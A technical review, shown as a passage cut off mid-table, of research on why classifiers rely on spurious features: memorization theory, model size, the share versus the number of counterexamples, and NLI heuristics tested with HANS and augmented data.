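Sagawa and colleagues explain why training favours the solution with less memorization, using a simpler, linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number of pure noise features. Any two training points have almost perpendicular noise vectors, so the model can memorize one point by adding a multiple of that point's noise vector to its weights, with almost no effect on its other predictions. Each memorized point makes the weights larger, but training favours small weights. When a logistic regression can fit all its training data, training without a penalty gradually approaches the direction of the smallest weights that classify every point correctly by a fixed margin.

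The researchers bounded the sum of squared weights that each kind of solution needs. Let n be the number of training points, n_min the number of counterexamples, s the typical squared length of a noise vector, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ positive constants. Some solution that uses the spurious feature and ignores the core feature has a sum of at most c₁ + c₂n_min/s. Every solution that uses the core feature and ignores the spurious one has a sum of at least c₃n/s, because noise in the core feature leaves a constant fraction of all the points to memorize. If n_min is small enough compared with n, the spurious solution has the smaller sum. The full theorem guarantees a worst-group error of at least two thirds for large models, but only if at most one training point in 2,001 is a counterexample. The simulation suggests the effect begins at far larger shares.

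This account requires the core feature to be noisy, which seems a poor description of a clear photograph of a bird. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows that memorization can keep a model relying on the spurious feature even when the core feature is fully reliable. In the paper's example, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of the training data and is multiplied by five to make it easier to learn. If no details distinguish individual examples, a model first uses the spurious feature, then slowly corrects this by shifting to the core feature, and does well on new counterexamples. When each example also has its own random noise, the model uses the noise to fit the counterexamples, and the training loss falls to zero before the model shifts to the core feature.

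Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this result for linear models that combines the two explanations. Slow correction gives the network time to memorize, and memorization then removes the errors that would have completed the correction. But the theorem is too extreme to predict how reliance changes with the share of counterexamples. Under the theorem, the model follows the spurious feature on all new inputs at any correlation strength above 50.1%, given unlimited data and a large enough spurious feature. Real networks improve steadily well before the correlation gets that weak.

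Some experiments on images support the same conclusion. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on a two-class Colored MNIST and found that they learned the colour quickly and the digit only later. Adding random noise to the images increased reliance on colour, although the noise contained no information about the label. Slow correction alone would not explain this, but memorization could, if the network uses the noise to memorize individual images. Smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) reduced reliance on colour. Neither explanation above accounts for this, because the choice of batch is only a minor detail in both.

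*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for the memorized images inside a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The study ranked the network's channels, which are groups of weights that each detect one pattern, by how strongly each affected the loss on a given group, then switched off the top one, two or three. Training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 percentage points on a minority group (22 of the 184 landbirds on water), but by no more than 2.2 points on the majority groups. Accuracy on new counterexamples stayed relatively stable, as one would expect if the channels held information about particular training images.

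The same network also shows the limits of memorization as an explanation:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% | 0.4 points |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% | 12.2 points |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% | 12.7 points |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% | 1.4 points |

Memorization can explain the gaps of about 12 points between training and test accuracy in the minority groups, but not why the network misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water that it had trained on. Those errors look more like a sign that training had not finished correcting the network's reliance on the background. You et al. argue that memorization is central to poor performance on minority groups, but it seems to account for less than half of the poor performance in this network. In a network trained until it made no training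 errors, memorization would have to account for nearly all of it.

### Do larger networks rely on it more?

If memorization is the problem, we might expect larger networks to do worse, since they can memorize more. Sagawa and colleagues found this on real images too. When they increased the width of a small ResNet trained on CelebA from 1 to 96, worst-group test error rose from 25.6% to more than 60%. On Waterbirds, they used random-feature models on top of a fixed pretrained network. The best model had 90 random features and an error of 26.6%, while no model large enough to fit all the training data got below 42.4%.

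All these models, like those in the simulation, were trained with the same total weight on each group in the loss. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary training more thoroughly, varying the depth and width of several kinds of image network and of the language model BERT, with and without pretraining. In almost all of these comparisons, larger models did no worse than smaller ones on the worst group. Among pretrained models, larger ones were consistently better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a pretrained ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Among models trained from random weights, larger ones did neither better nor worse.

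These findings are compatible. Extra weight on the counterexamples forces a small model to find a rule that works for them, because it can't memorize them all. A large model can memorize them whatever their weight, so the weighting doesn't force it to find such a rule. In ordinary training, the counterexamples already have little influence on the small model, so making it larger does little harm. The claim that large models are more prone to spurious correlations therefore holds for weighted training in these experiments, but not for training in general. A theoretical study, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), likewise finds that in a regression problem with two groups, increasing model size generally improves performance on the minority or leaves it stable.

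A network's size may still matter for reasons other than memorizing individual examples. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. With enough data, ordinary linear regression learns to ignore a spurious feature, apart from random error. But a penalty on squared weights can make the model use it. One weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two weights of 1/2 add only 1/2 in total, so the model can reduce the penalty by splitting the weight between the core feature and a correlated spurious one.

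Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide random-feature model makes almost the same predictions as a linear regression with such a penalty, even when the model is trained without one. The model can therefore still rely somewhat on the spurious feature, however small the explicit penalty is. The size of this built-in penalty depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each feature, and shrinks as the number of training examples grows relative to the size of the input. With one nearly linear activation function, the reliance almost vanished.

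They also show that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty that minimizes error on new data of the same kind falls in a range where a larger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning a model for average performance will then leave it with some reliance on the spurious feature, because that feature helps predict the answer on such data.

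## Is it the share of counterexamples or their number that matters?

Most of the experiments described so far changed the share of counterexamples while keeping the size of the training set fixed, so the number of counterexamples changed too. A share of 1% is about 550 counterexamples in a Colored MNIST training set of 55,000 images, but 50 in a set of 5,000. Raising the share from 1% to 5% in the larger set adds about 2,200 counterexamples, so any rise in accuracy could come from the larger share or the larger number. The simulation by Sagawa and colleagues has the same problem, since balancing the groups also multiplied the number of counterexamples by five.

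If only the number of counterexamples matters, 500 good ones are enough however large the dataset grows, but if only their share matters, doubling the dataset means doubling the counterexamples too.

### What each account predicts

Two changes to a training set would tell the accounts apart:

| Change to the training set | If only the number matters | If only the share matters |
|---|---|---|
| Add ordinary examples, keep the same counterexamples | Accuracy on counterexamples stays the same | Accuracy on counterexamples falls |
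| Add both in proportion | Accuracy on counterexamples rises | Accuracy on counterexamples stays the same |

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, give a formula that fits the first account. They model a group's error as σ²n_g^(−a) + τ²n^(−b) + δ, where n_g is the number of training examples from that group, n is the total number, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is. The exponents a and b are positive, and σ², τ² and δ are never negative. If a is 1/2, for example, quadrupling the group's own examples halves the first term. Adding examples from other groups does not change the first term and cannot increase the second, so under this formula extra majority data never increases the minority's error.

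That is reasonable when the same rule works for every group and the majority helps to teach it. With a spurious correlation, though, ordinary examples also teach a rule that is wrong for the minority. Both explanations in the previous section therefore predict that adding ordinary examples does harm. In the two-weight model, the pull on the core weight depends on the share p, not the number of examples. In the memorization model, extra ordinary examples increase how much memorization the core feature requires, but not how much the spurious feature requires.

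### Changing the two amounts separately

Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, varied the numbers of ordinary images and counterexamples independently, but they measured reliance only indirectly, using the two-network method of Nam and colleagues. A helper network learns the spurious feature, here colour, and a second network weights each training image by the helper's loss divided by the sum of the two networks' losses. If the helper relies on colour, its loss is high on counterexamples, so they get more weight and the second network learns the digit. High accuracy in the second network therefore suggests that the helper relies heavily on colour.

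The researchers started with datasets that had about 1% counterexamples and removed images from the helper's training set, while the second network always trained on the full dataset. Besides Colored MNIST and the BFFHQ faces, they used Dogs & Cats, in which the animal's colour is the spurious feature. The table gives the second network's accuracy.

| Ordinary images kept for the helper | Counterexamples kept for the helper | Resulting share | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
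|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 0.6% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.2% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 0.3% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

The last three rows are relevant to the disputed prediction. From bottom to top, the number of counterexamples stays the same (about 98 in Colored MNIST) while the number of ordinary images rises from about 10,900 to 54,500. The second network's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 81.6%, which suggests that the helper came to rely more on colour. Two intermediate settings, with 40% and 80% of the ordinary images, follow the same trend, except for a negligible dip on Dogs & Cats.

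The first and last rows have the same share of counterexamples, but one has five times as many as the other. Accuracy was 5 to 8 points higher with the smaller helper set, though it should have been the same if only the share mattered. Taken at face value, this means that a helper trained on fewer images relies more on the spurious feature, even at the same share.

Memorization could also explain that gap. When the researchers removed 80% of the counterexamples, the helper could no longer memorize them, so its loss on them would have been high even if its reliance on colour had not changed. The second network would then have given them more weight and scored better. The comparison with a fixed number of counterexamples is less affected, because a helper that has learned colour can classify unseen ordinary images about as easily as those it trained on. Even so, a direct measurement of the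 helper's reliance on colour would be more convincing.

### Smaller versions of the same datasets

Arora and Mazumder (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, although their aim was to reduce reliance on spurious features when data are scarce. For comparison, they trained plain networks on small random samples of standard datasets. Their reduced Colored MNIST has 3,000 images, a twentieth of the 60,000 that Nam and colleagues used. Both studies used the same test set and similar small networks without convolutions.

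| Share of counterexamples | Number in the reduced set | Accuracy, reduced set | Number in the full set | Accuracy, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 39.5% | 600 | 50.3% |
| 2% | 60 | 43.7% | 1,200 | 62.3% |
| 5% | 150 | 58.7% | 3,000 | 77.6% |

At the same share, the full dataset gave accuracies 11 to 19 points higher. This result changes little if we instead use the full-dataset accuracies from Lee and colleagues' study of evaluation methods, which were 49.9%, 66.8% and 81.6% at these three shares.

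The share of counterexamples is clearly not all that matters, but these gaps do not isolate the effect of their number either. A network with 3,000 images has fewer examples of every digit to learn from. It may also have trained for fewer steps, which would leave less time for slow correction. Nam and colleagues made 100 passes through the data in batches of 256, or about 23,000 steps, while the same number of passes through 3,000 images would take only 1,200.

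We can avoid some of these problems by comparing training sets with the same number of counterexamples. Arora and Mazumder also trained on sets of 600 and 1,200 images with 5% counterexamples. These contain 30 and 60 counterexamples, as many as the 3,000-image sets at 1% and 2%. Their other small datasets have close matches among the full-size results of Nam and colleagues (for Corrupted CIFAR-10) and of Lee, Park and colleagues (for BFFHQ). Each row of the table below shows results for a small set with 5% counterexamples, then for that set enlarged in two ways.

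| Dataset and change in size | Small set | More ordinary images, about the same number of counterexamples | More of both, same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 600 to 3,000 | 47.5% | 39.5% | 58.7% |
| Colored MNIST, 1,200 to 3,000 | 57.0% | 43.7% | 58.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (weather and other effects), 5,000 to 50,000 | 29.4% | 17.9% | 45.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (noise and blur), 5,000 to 50,000 | 30.8% | 17.4% | 41.3% |
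| BFFHQ, 2,000 to 19,200 | 59.9% | 55.6% | 82.9% |

Adding only ordinary images lowered accuracy in every row, by 4 to 13 points. The share account predicts this drop, which contradicts both the idea that only the number matters and Rolf and colleagues' formula. Accuracy fell even though the added images also contain digits, objects and faces from which the network could have learned the core feature. Shorter training can't explain the drop, because the same number of passes over a larger dataset takes at least as many steps.

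Adding both kinds of image in proportion raised accuracy in every row, so a larger dataset also helps when the share stays fixed. One reason may be that a network can memorize 30 exceptions more easily than 3,000. But the benefit varies a good deal. On Colored MNIST at a 5% share, going from 600 to 3,000 images added 11 points, while going from 1,200 to 3,000 added less than 2.

The first two rows are the most reliable because all their figures come from one paper, although it gives no error ranges for the two smallest sets. The Corrupted CIFAR-10 rows compare a ResNet-18 trained on the small sets with a ResNet-20 trained on the full ones. This may be why, at a 1% share, scores were slightly higher with the small sets than with the full ones (25.0% against 22.7% and 20.7%). The 4-point drop in the BFFHQ row is small enough that it could come from different ways of choosing which version of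 the network to report.

BFFHQ also differs from the others in how much the share matters. Enlarging BFFHQ tenfold at a fixed share added 23 points, far more than the drop from adding only ordinary images. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) addresses such differences between datasets by proposing that the separability of subgroups in a model's internal representation predicts how much a subgroup's share of the training data will affect performance. It reports consistent results across several datasets and models.

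### How often a shortcut appears and how reliable it is

Every image in Colored MNIST has a colour, but many spurious features are absent from most of the data. A particular actor's name, for example, is missing from most film reviews. The strength of the correlation then depends on how often the feature appears and, when it does, how often it agrees with the label.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) varied the share and the number of counterexamples separately. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify 24,862 excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In some excerpts, they replaced an actor's name with one chosen name if the review was positive and another if it was negative. They then measured how much accuracy fell when they replaced the original name in a review with the one associated with the opposite sentiment.

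When each name appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified nearly all such test reviews. At 0.3% (about 75 reviews), accuracy fell by 33 points on average. At 0.1% (about 25 reviews), the effect depended on the name. Inserting the "positive" name into negative reviews lowered accuracy by 15.9 points for Morgan Freeman and 14.9 for Cate Blanchett, but by less than one point for Meryl Streep and Tom Hanks.

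In all these runs, the chosen names always agreed with the label, so the share of counterexamples was zero. Yet the model's reliance on the names went from slight to almost complete as the number of supporting examples grew. Evidently, the network learns a spurious feature only if it appears often enough. This is another way ordinary examples can do harm, and it may help explain why the helper network relied more on colour when it had more ordinary images.

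Eshuijs and colleagues then lowered the purity of each name, meaning the share of its appearances that agree with the label, while keeping its frequency at 0.1%. At 80% purity, about 20 reviews supported the association and 5 contradicted it, and accuracy on the conflicting reviews still fell by 4 points. The 5 contradicting reviews are a fifth of those containing the name but only 0.02% of the training set. When a feature is rare, the minority fraction p can make a fairly weak correlation look almost perfect, so the share of counterexamples among examples that contain the feature is more informative.

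### A task on which balanced data did worst

Reducing both the share and the number of counterexamples can sometimes help a network learn the core feature. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to say whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The training set had 16,384 lists, and the spurious feature was whether the largest number in each list was odd or even.

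With 50% counterexamples, none of the 30 training runs of a two-layer network reached perfect accuracy on new counterexamples, compared with 13 runs at 30% and 23 at 10%. A one-layer network showed the opposite pattern, succeeding in 10 of 30 runs at 50% counterexamples and none at 10%.

Chou and Hoang suggest that the two-layer network quickly learns the spurious feature, after which the ordinary examples produce almost no gradient and the counterexamples drive most of the further learning. At the end of training in the runs with 10% counterexamples, the gradient from counterexamples was 9 to 17 times as large as the gradient from ordinary examples. But the one-layer network had a ratio of about 9 and still failed, so a large gradient from counterexamples is not enough for success. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

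When counterexamples make up 50% of the data, the largest number carries no information about the answer, so a network that fails has not learned to add up the list correctly, which is a different problem from relying on a spurious feature. The measure of success is also unusual, since a run counted if it reached perfect accuracy at any checkpoint, even if it later got worse. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 runs at 10% counterexamples succeeded by this measure, but 15 of them later returned to near-complete reliance on the spurious feature.

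## How many counterexamples does it take to break a heuristic in natural language inference?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A classifier labels each pair as entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction or neutral. Researchers often train it on MultiNLI (MNLI), which has 392,702 training pairs. Paid online workers wrote the hypotheses for given premises.

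Workers asked to write a sentence that follows from a premise can save effort by reusing the premise's words. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this habit is why heavy word overlap usually goes with entailment in MNLI. Overlap is a spurious feature, because "the lawyer saw the actor" does not entail "the actor saw the lawyer", although both contain the same words. A counterexample is a pair like this one, with high overlap but no entailment.

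### The HANS test set

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to find out whether models rely on overlap between premise and hypothesis. It covers three heuristics. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic labels a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. The subsequence heuristic also requires those words to form an unbroken run in the premise, and the constituent heuristic requires them to form a complete phrase or clause in it.

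A program filled in each of 30 sentence templates 1,000 times. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the templates, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large body of text, on MNLI. The table shows how many MNLI training pairs support or contradict each heuristic, and how accurate BERT was on the HANS pairs where the heuristic fails.

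| Heuristic | A pair on which it fails | Supporting pairs in MNLI | Contradicting pairs in MNLI | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 | 16% |

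The counts overlap, since every constituent case is also a subsequence case and every subsequence case is also a lexical overlap case. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set and at least 95% on the HANS pairs where the heuristics work. On pairs that swap subject and object, as in the lawyer and actor example, it scored 0%. Three other networks with different designs did worse than BERT on most of the pairs where the heuristics fail.

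The difficulty of the sentences does not explain this pattern. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, but they were about equally accurate whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

The 261 pairs that contradict the heuristic are only 0.07% of MNLI, but they are 11% of the pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. As with the actors' names in film reviews, the share among examples that contain the feature is more informative. But 11% overstates the evidence against the heuristic, because in 133 of the 261 pairs the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (for example, the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care"). A model could handle these with a separate rule about negation and still rely on overlap. Without them, the share is about 6%.

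### Adding 30,000 pairs

McCoy and colleagues retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates. Half of the new pairs were counterexamples, which raised the share of counterexamples among full-overlap pairs to about 47% and almost removed the correlation. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same (84.1% before, 84.4% after). One network improved only from 1% to 26% on the difficult lexical overlap pairs because its design ignores word order, which no number of counterexamples could have taught it to use.

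A model can get a perfect score here by learning the templates, without dropping the heuristic anywhere else. To check, the researchers ran five more experiments, each time leaving six of the 30 templates out of the added data and testing the model on those six. Over the five experiments, this covered all 15 templates on which the heuristics fail. BERT scored above 80% on seven of them, 57% on one and below 50% on the other seven. Some of the results were:

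| Template left out of training | BERT trained on MNLI only | BERT trained with the other templates added |
|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 100% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 22% | 98% |
| The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | 6% | 39% |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 0% |
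| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 39% | 8% |

In the last row, the added data made BERT worse. That data still contained pairs with a similar "and" in which the hypothesis does follow, and BERT seems to have learned to associate such sentences with entailment. The reverse happened when the researchers left out the passive sentences whose hypothesis follows and kept those whose hypothesis does not. Accuracy on the omitted sentences fell from 100% to 0%. In these cases, BERT apparently replaced one shortcut with another that fitted the format of the new sentences.

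A test on sentences from outside HANS also gave a mixed result. The sentences were comparisons, which HANS does not contain. In one example, the premise says that a cat is not more nasty than a dog, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. Adding the 30,000 pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed comparisons from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short.

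### Adding a few hundred

Min and colleagues used far fewer counterexamples, which they made by swapping the subject and object of sentences from MNLI. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each set size. The pairs differ from HANS in vocabulary and some of the grammar, so memorizing HANS templates could not help.

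The third column below combines these doses with McCoy and colleagues' counts of full-overlap pairs in MNLI. The last three columns show accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

| Pairs added | Share of MNLI | Counterexamples among full-overlap pairs | Subject and object swapped | Other non-entailed pairs | Entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 11% | 19% | 30% | 96% |
| 101 | 0.03% | 14% | 53% | 44% | 93% |
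| 405 | 0.1% | 24% | 100% | 64% | 77% |
| 1,215 | 0.3% | 41% | 100% | 66% | 77% |

Min and colleagues give MNLI's size as 297,000 pairs, which would make the shares in the second column about a third higher. Even then, they would be tiny compared with those in the image experiments. The shares look less extreme in the third column, because full overlap is rare in MNLI and a few hundred pairs change the balance considerably.

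Accuracy on all the non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 28% to 46%, 71% and 73%, so almost all of the gain came from the first 405 pairs. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout. But BERT became less accurate on overlap pairs that are entailed, so the average of the two accuracies on overlap pairs rose only from 62% to 75%. BERT had partly learned to answer "entailment" less often when the words overlap.

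The added pairs contained only one kind of change, but accuracy also improved on some other sentence types. With the largest number of added pairs, it rose from 33% to 83% on non-entailed pairs with relative clauses ("the banker who the tourists saw") and from 41% to 89% on those with prepositional phrases ("the judge behind the manager"). Min and colleagues infer that BERT already had information about sentence structure from pretraining but that MNLI provided too little training signal to use it, so a small number of examples was enough to connect that information to the task.

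Passive sentences were an exception. BERT scored 13% on pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers", wrongly accepting the other 87%. It accepted only 67% of correct passive pairs, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors". The nouns keep their order in the incorrect pairs and swap places in the correct ones, so BERT may have learned to check the order of the nouns in passives instead of working out who did what.

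The model also still relied largely on the subsequence and constituent heuristics. On examples where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 5% to 23% for subsequence and from 13% to 18% for constituent. Increasing the number of counterexample pairs from 405 to 1,215 did not improve either result, so more counterexamples of the same kind would probably not have eliminated this reliance.

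The kind of pair mattered as much as the number. When Min and colleagues used the swapped sentence as the hypothesis but kept the original MNLI premise, 1,215 pairs raised accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs to only 44%. The premise and hypothesis in such pairs often share fewer words, so the pairs contradict the heuristic less directly. Pairs of randomly shuffled sentences with random labels did not reliably improve accuracy, no matter how many were added.

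### Removing the counterexamples already there

Some pretrained models do better than chance on HANS without any added training pairs. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is due to the few counterexamples already in MNLI. Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailed pairs with full word overlap, which is more than the 261 McCoy and colleagues counted but still under 0.2% of the data.

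The researchers ranked the non-entailed pairs by overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest, and accuracy on HANS fell steadily. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not lower accuracy. Since 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, most of the removed pairs had only partial overlap. The models had evidently learned from these as well, so counting only perfect counterexamples understates the evidence against the heuristic.

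A much smaller removal lowered accuracy on a second task, which is to say whether two questions mean the same thing. In Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of about 364,000 pairs, questions made up of the same words usually do. Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples to this pattern, or 0.06% of the data, from the training set of a BERT model that was also learning related tasks. Its accuracy on PAWS, a test set of questions with rearranged words, fell from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

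Some counterexamples are also harder to learn from than others. Models trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but improved slowly on PAWS, to around 90%. HANS sentences come from a handful of templates and average 9 words, while PAWS sentences average 21 words and have more complex grammar. A few hundred counterexamples may therefore be enough for the sentences in HANS but not for more varied ones.

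Longer training helps a model use the counterexamples it has. In Tu and colleagues' runs, BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A model that corrected its reliance on the heuristic slowly would show this pattern. BERT reached 62.5% on HANS as a whole, compared with 53.8% in McCoy and colleagues' study. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model pretrained on ten times as much text, reached 77.1%. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues trained BERT again on 63,390 MNLI pairs that were hard for a simpler model, which brought it to 70.5% on HANS. Training it again on the same number of random pairs gave 63.6%.

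### Is the gap in the data or in the model?

A model may fail a test set like HANS because its training data lacked the relevant examples, or because it cannot learn the pattern at all. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell. They train a model on the original data, continue training on a small sample from the difficult test set, and then measure accuracy on the rest of that set and on the original test set. They distinguish three outcomes:

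- If the model now does well on both, the original data had a gap.
- If neither accuracy changes, the model has a weakness that a few examples cannot fix.
- If accuracy on the original test set falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, for example because the difficult set has a shortcut of its own.

Liu and colleagues tried this on two NLI networks that predate BERT. One difficult set added "and true is true" to every hypothesis, and another added "and false is not true", which misleads models that link negation with contradiction. On both sets, one of the networks closed over 90% of the gap with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI. Neither network made much progress on misspelled words, even with more examples.

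On questions about numbers, 100 examples closed the whole gap for the same network, but its accuracy on MNLI fell substantially. The network had hardly learned arithmetic from so few examples. Three simple rules are enough to score above 80% on this set. Of its hypotheses, 35% contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labeled neutral.

Inoculation alone cannot show that a model has dropped a heuristic, because the added examples and the test examples share a format. A network could handle "and true is true" by learning to ignore that phrase. Liu and colleagues' reading comprehension results have the same problem. Training on 400 passages that each ended with a misleading sentence closed about 60% of the gap for one model, but that model probably learned to ignore the last sentence. Showing that a model has dropped a heuristic also requires tests on formats it has not seen,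 like those of McCoy and Min.

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied the method to RoBERTa on inferences from tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on similar altered examples but lowered it on the original test sets.

### When people write the counterexamples

Templates work only if researchers already know the heuristic. Counterfactually augmented data are meant to avoid this requirement. People edit an existing example as little as possible to make a different label correct, for instance by changing "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking". The unchanged text then appears with both labels, so the model should learn not to rely on it.

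Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They used 8,300 pairs, of which about 1,700 were originals from SNLI, an older NLI dataset, and the rest were edited versions. RoBERTa trained on this set did no better on MNLI than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and it did worse on the sentences ending in "and false is not true". On HANS-style pairs, accuracy stayed below 3%. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary one.

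*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why such edits can backfire. If people always change the verb, the number "two" appears equally often with both labels. The model then learns to ignore numbers as if they were spurious, although changing "two" to "three" can make a sentence false. Joshi and He prove for a linear model that editing too few core features, the ones that determine the label, can cause larger errors than not editing at all.

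They found the same problem in real data, using training sets of 1,400 pairs. RoBERTa trained only on edits that insert words scored 79.3% on new insertions, against 74.9% after training on ordinary data. But it did worse on other types of edit, scoring 67.8% against 75.2% on edits that replace single words and 55.0% against 69.3% on edits involving negation. Training on more types of edit, with the total number of pairs fixed, improved accuracy on MNLI.

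The edits strengthened the known spurious correlations between high overlap and entailment, and between negation and contradiction. People who rewrite sentences with little effort seem to fall back on the same habits that created the correlations. Looser rewriting may do better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that, in sentiment classification, machine-written counterfactuals that go beyond minimal edits improved generalization more than minimal ones did.

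### Recent models

Models trained in the original way still rely on the heuristic. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. The paper's method for finding and counteracting shortcuts raised the score on those pairs to 54.3%, but with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs.

Large language models usually do the task from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MNLI, so they are less likely to learn that dataset's particular correlation. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) note in *Lost in Inference* that GPT-3 was the only major release until then to come with a score on any NLI benchmark. They tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS and four other benchmarks. Accuracy on HANS was poor without worked examples in the prompt and much better with even one. They found almost no HANS text in the training data of two similar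 models, so the tested models probably hadn't memorized the answers.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested for shortcuts by deleting all the nouns from MNLI pairs, which should make most of them impossible to judge properly. Fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% of its advantage over guessing. Among the prompted models, GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. The prompted models therefore seem to depend less on the cues left in MNLI. But on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept more of their advantage than RoBERTa did.

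Word overlap is also a shortcut in *JustLogic* (2025), a newer test of logical reasoning in which a model reads a paragraph and says whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. True and false statements always repeat a proposition from the paragraph, while uncertain ones do not, and a rule based on overlap alone scores 71.8%. When the researchers rescored the models on questions where this rule cannot help, GPT-5.5's lead over the older Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points. The shortcut had inflated the scores of weaker models considerably and that of the strongest model very little.

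## What makes one text classifier need ten counterexamples and another thousands?

BERT learned not to confuse subjects with objects from about 400 counterexamples, but it still relied heavily on the subsequence heuristic after training on 1,215 of the same kind. The reason is hard to find using MNLI, because its sentences contain many overlapping cues of unknown strength. Several groups have therefore run experiments that control how often a spurious feature points to the wrong label.

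### Sentences that fit two rules

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), in which every ordinary training sentence fits two rules. One rule depends on a surface feature of the words or letters, and the other on a linguistic feature that takes some knowledge of grammar to detect.

| Type | Feature | Question that decides the label |
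|---|---|---|
| Surface | Absolute position | Is the first word "the"? |
| Surface | Length | Is the sentence longer than a set number of words? |
| Surface | Lexical content | Does the sentence contain "the"? |
| Surface | Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? |
| Surface | Orthography | Is the sentence in title case? |
| Linguistic | Morphology | Is there an irregular past verb, such as "slept"? |
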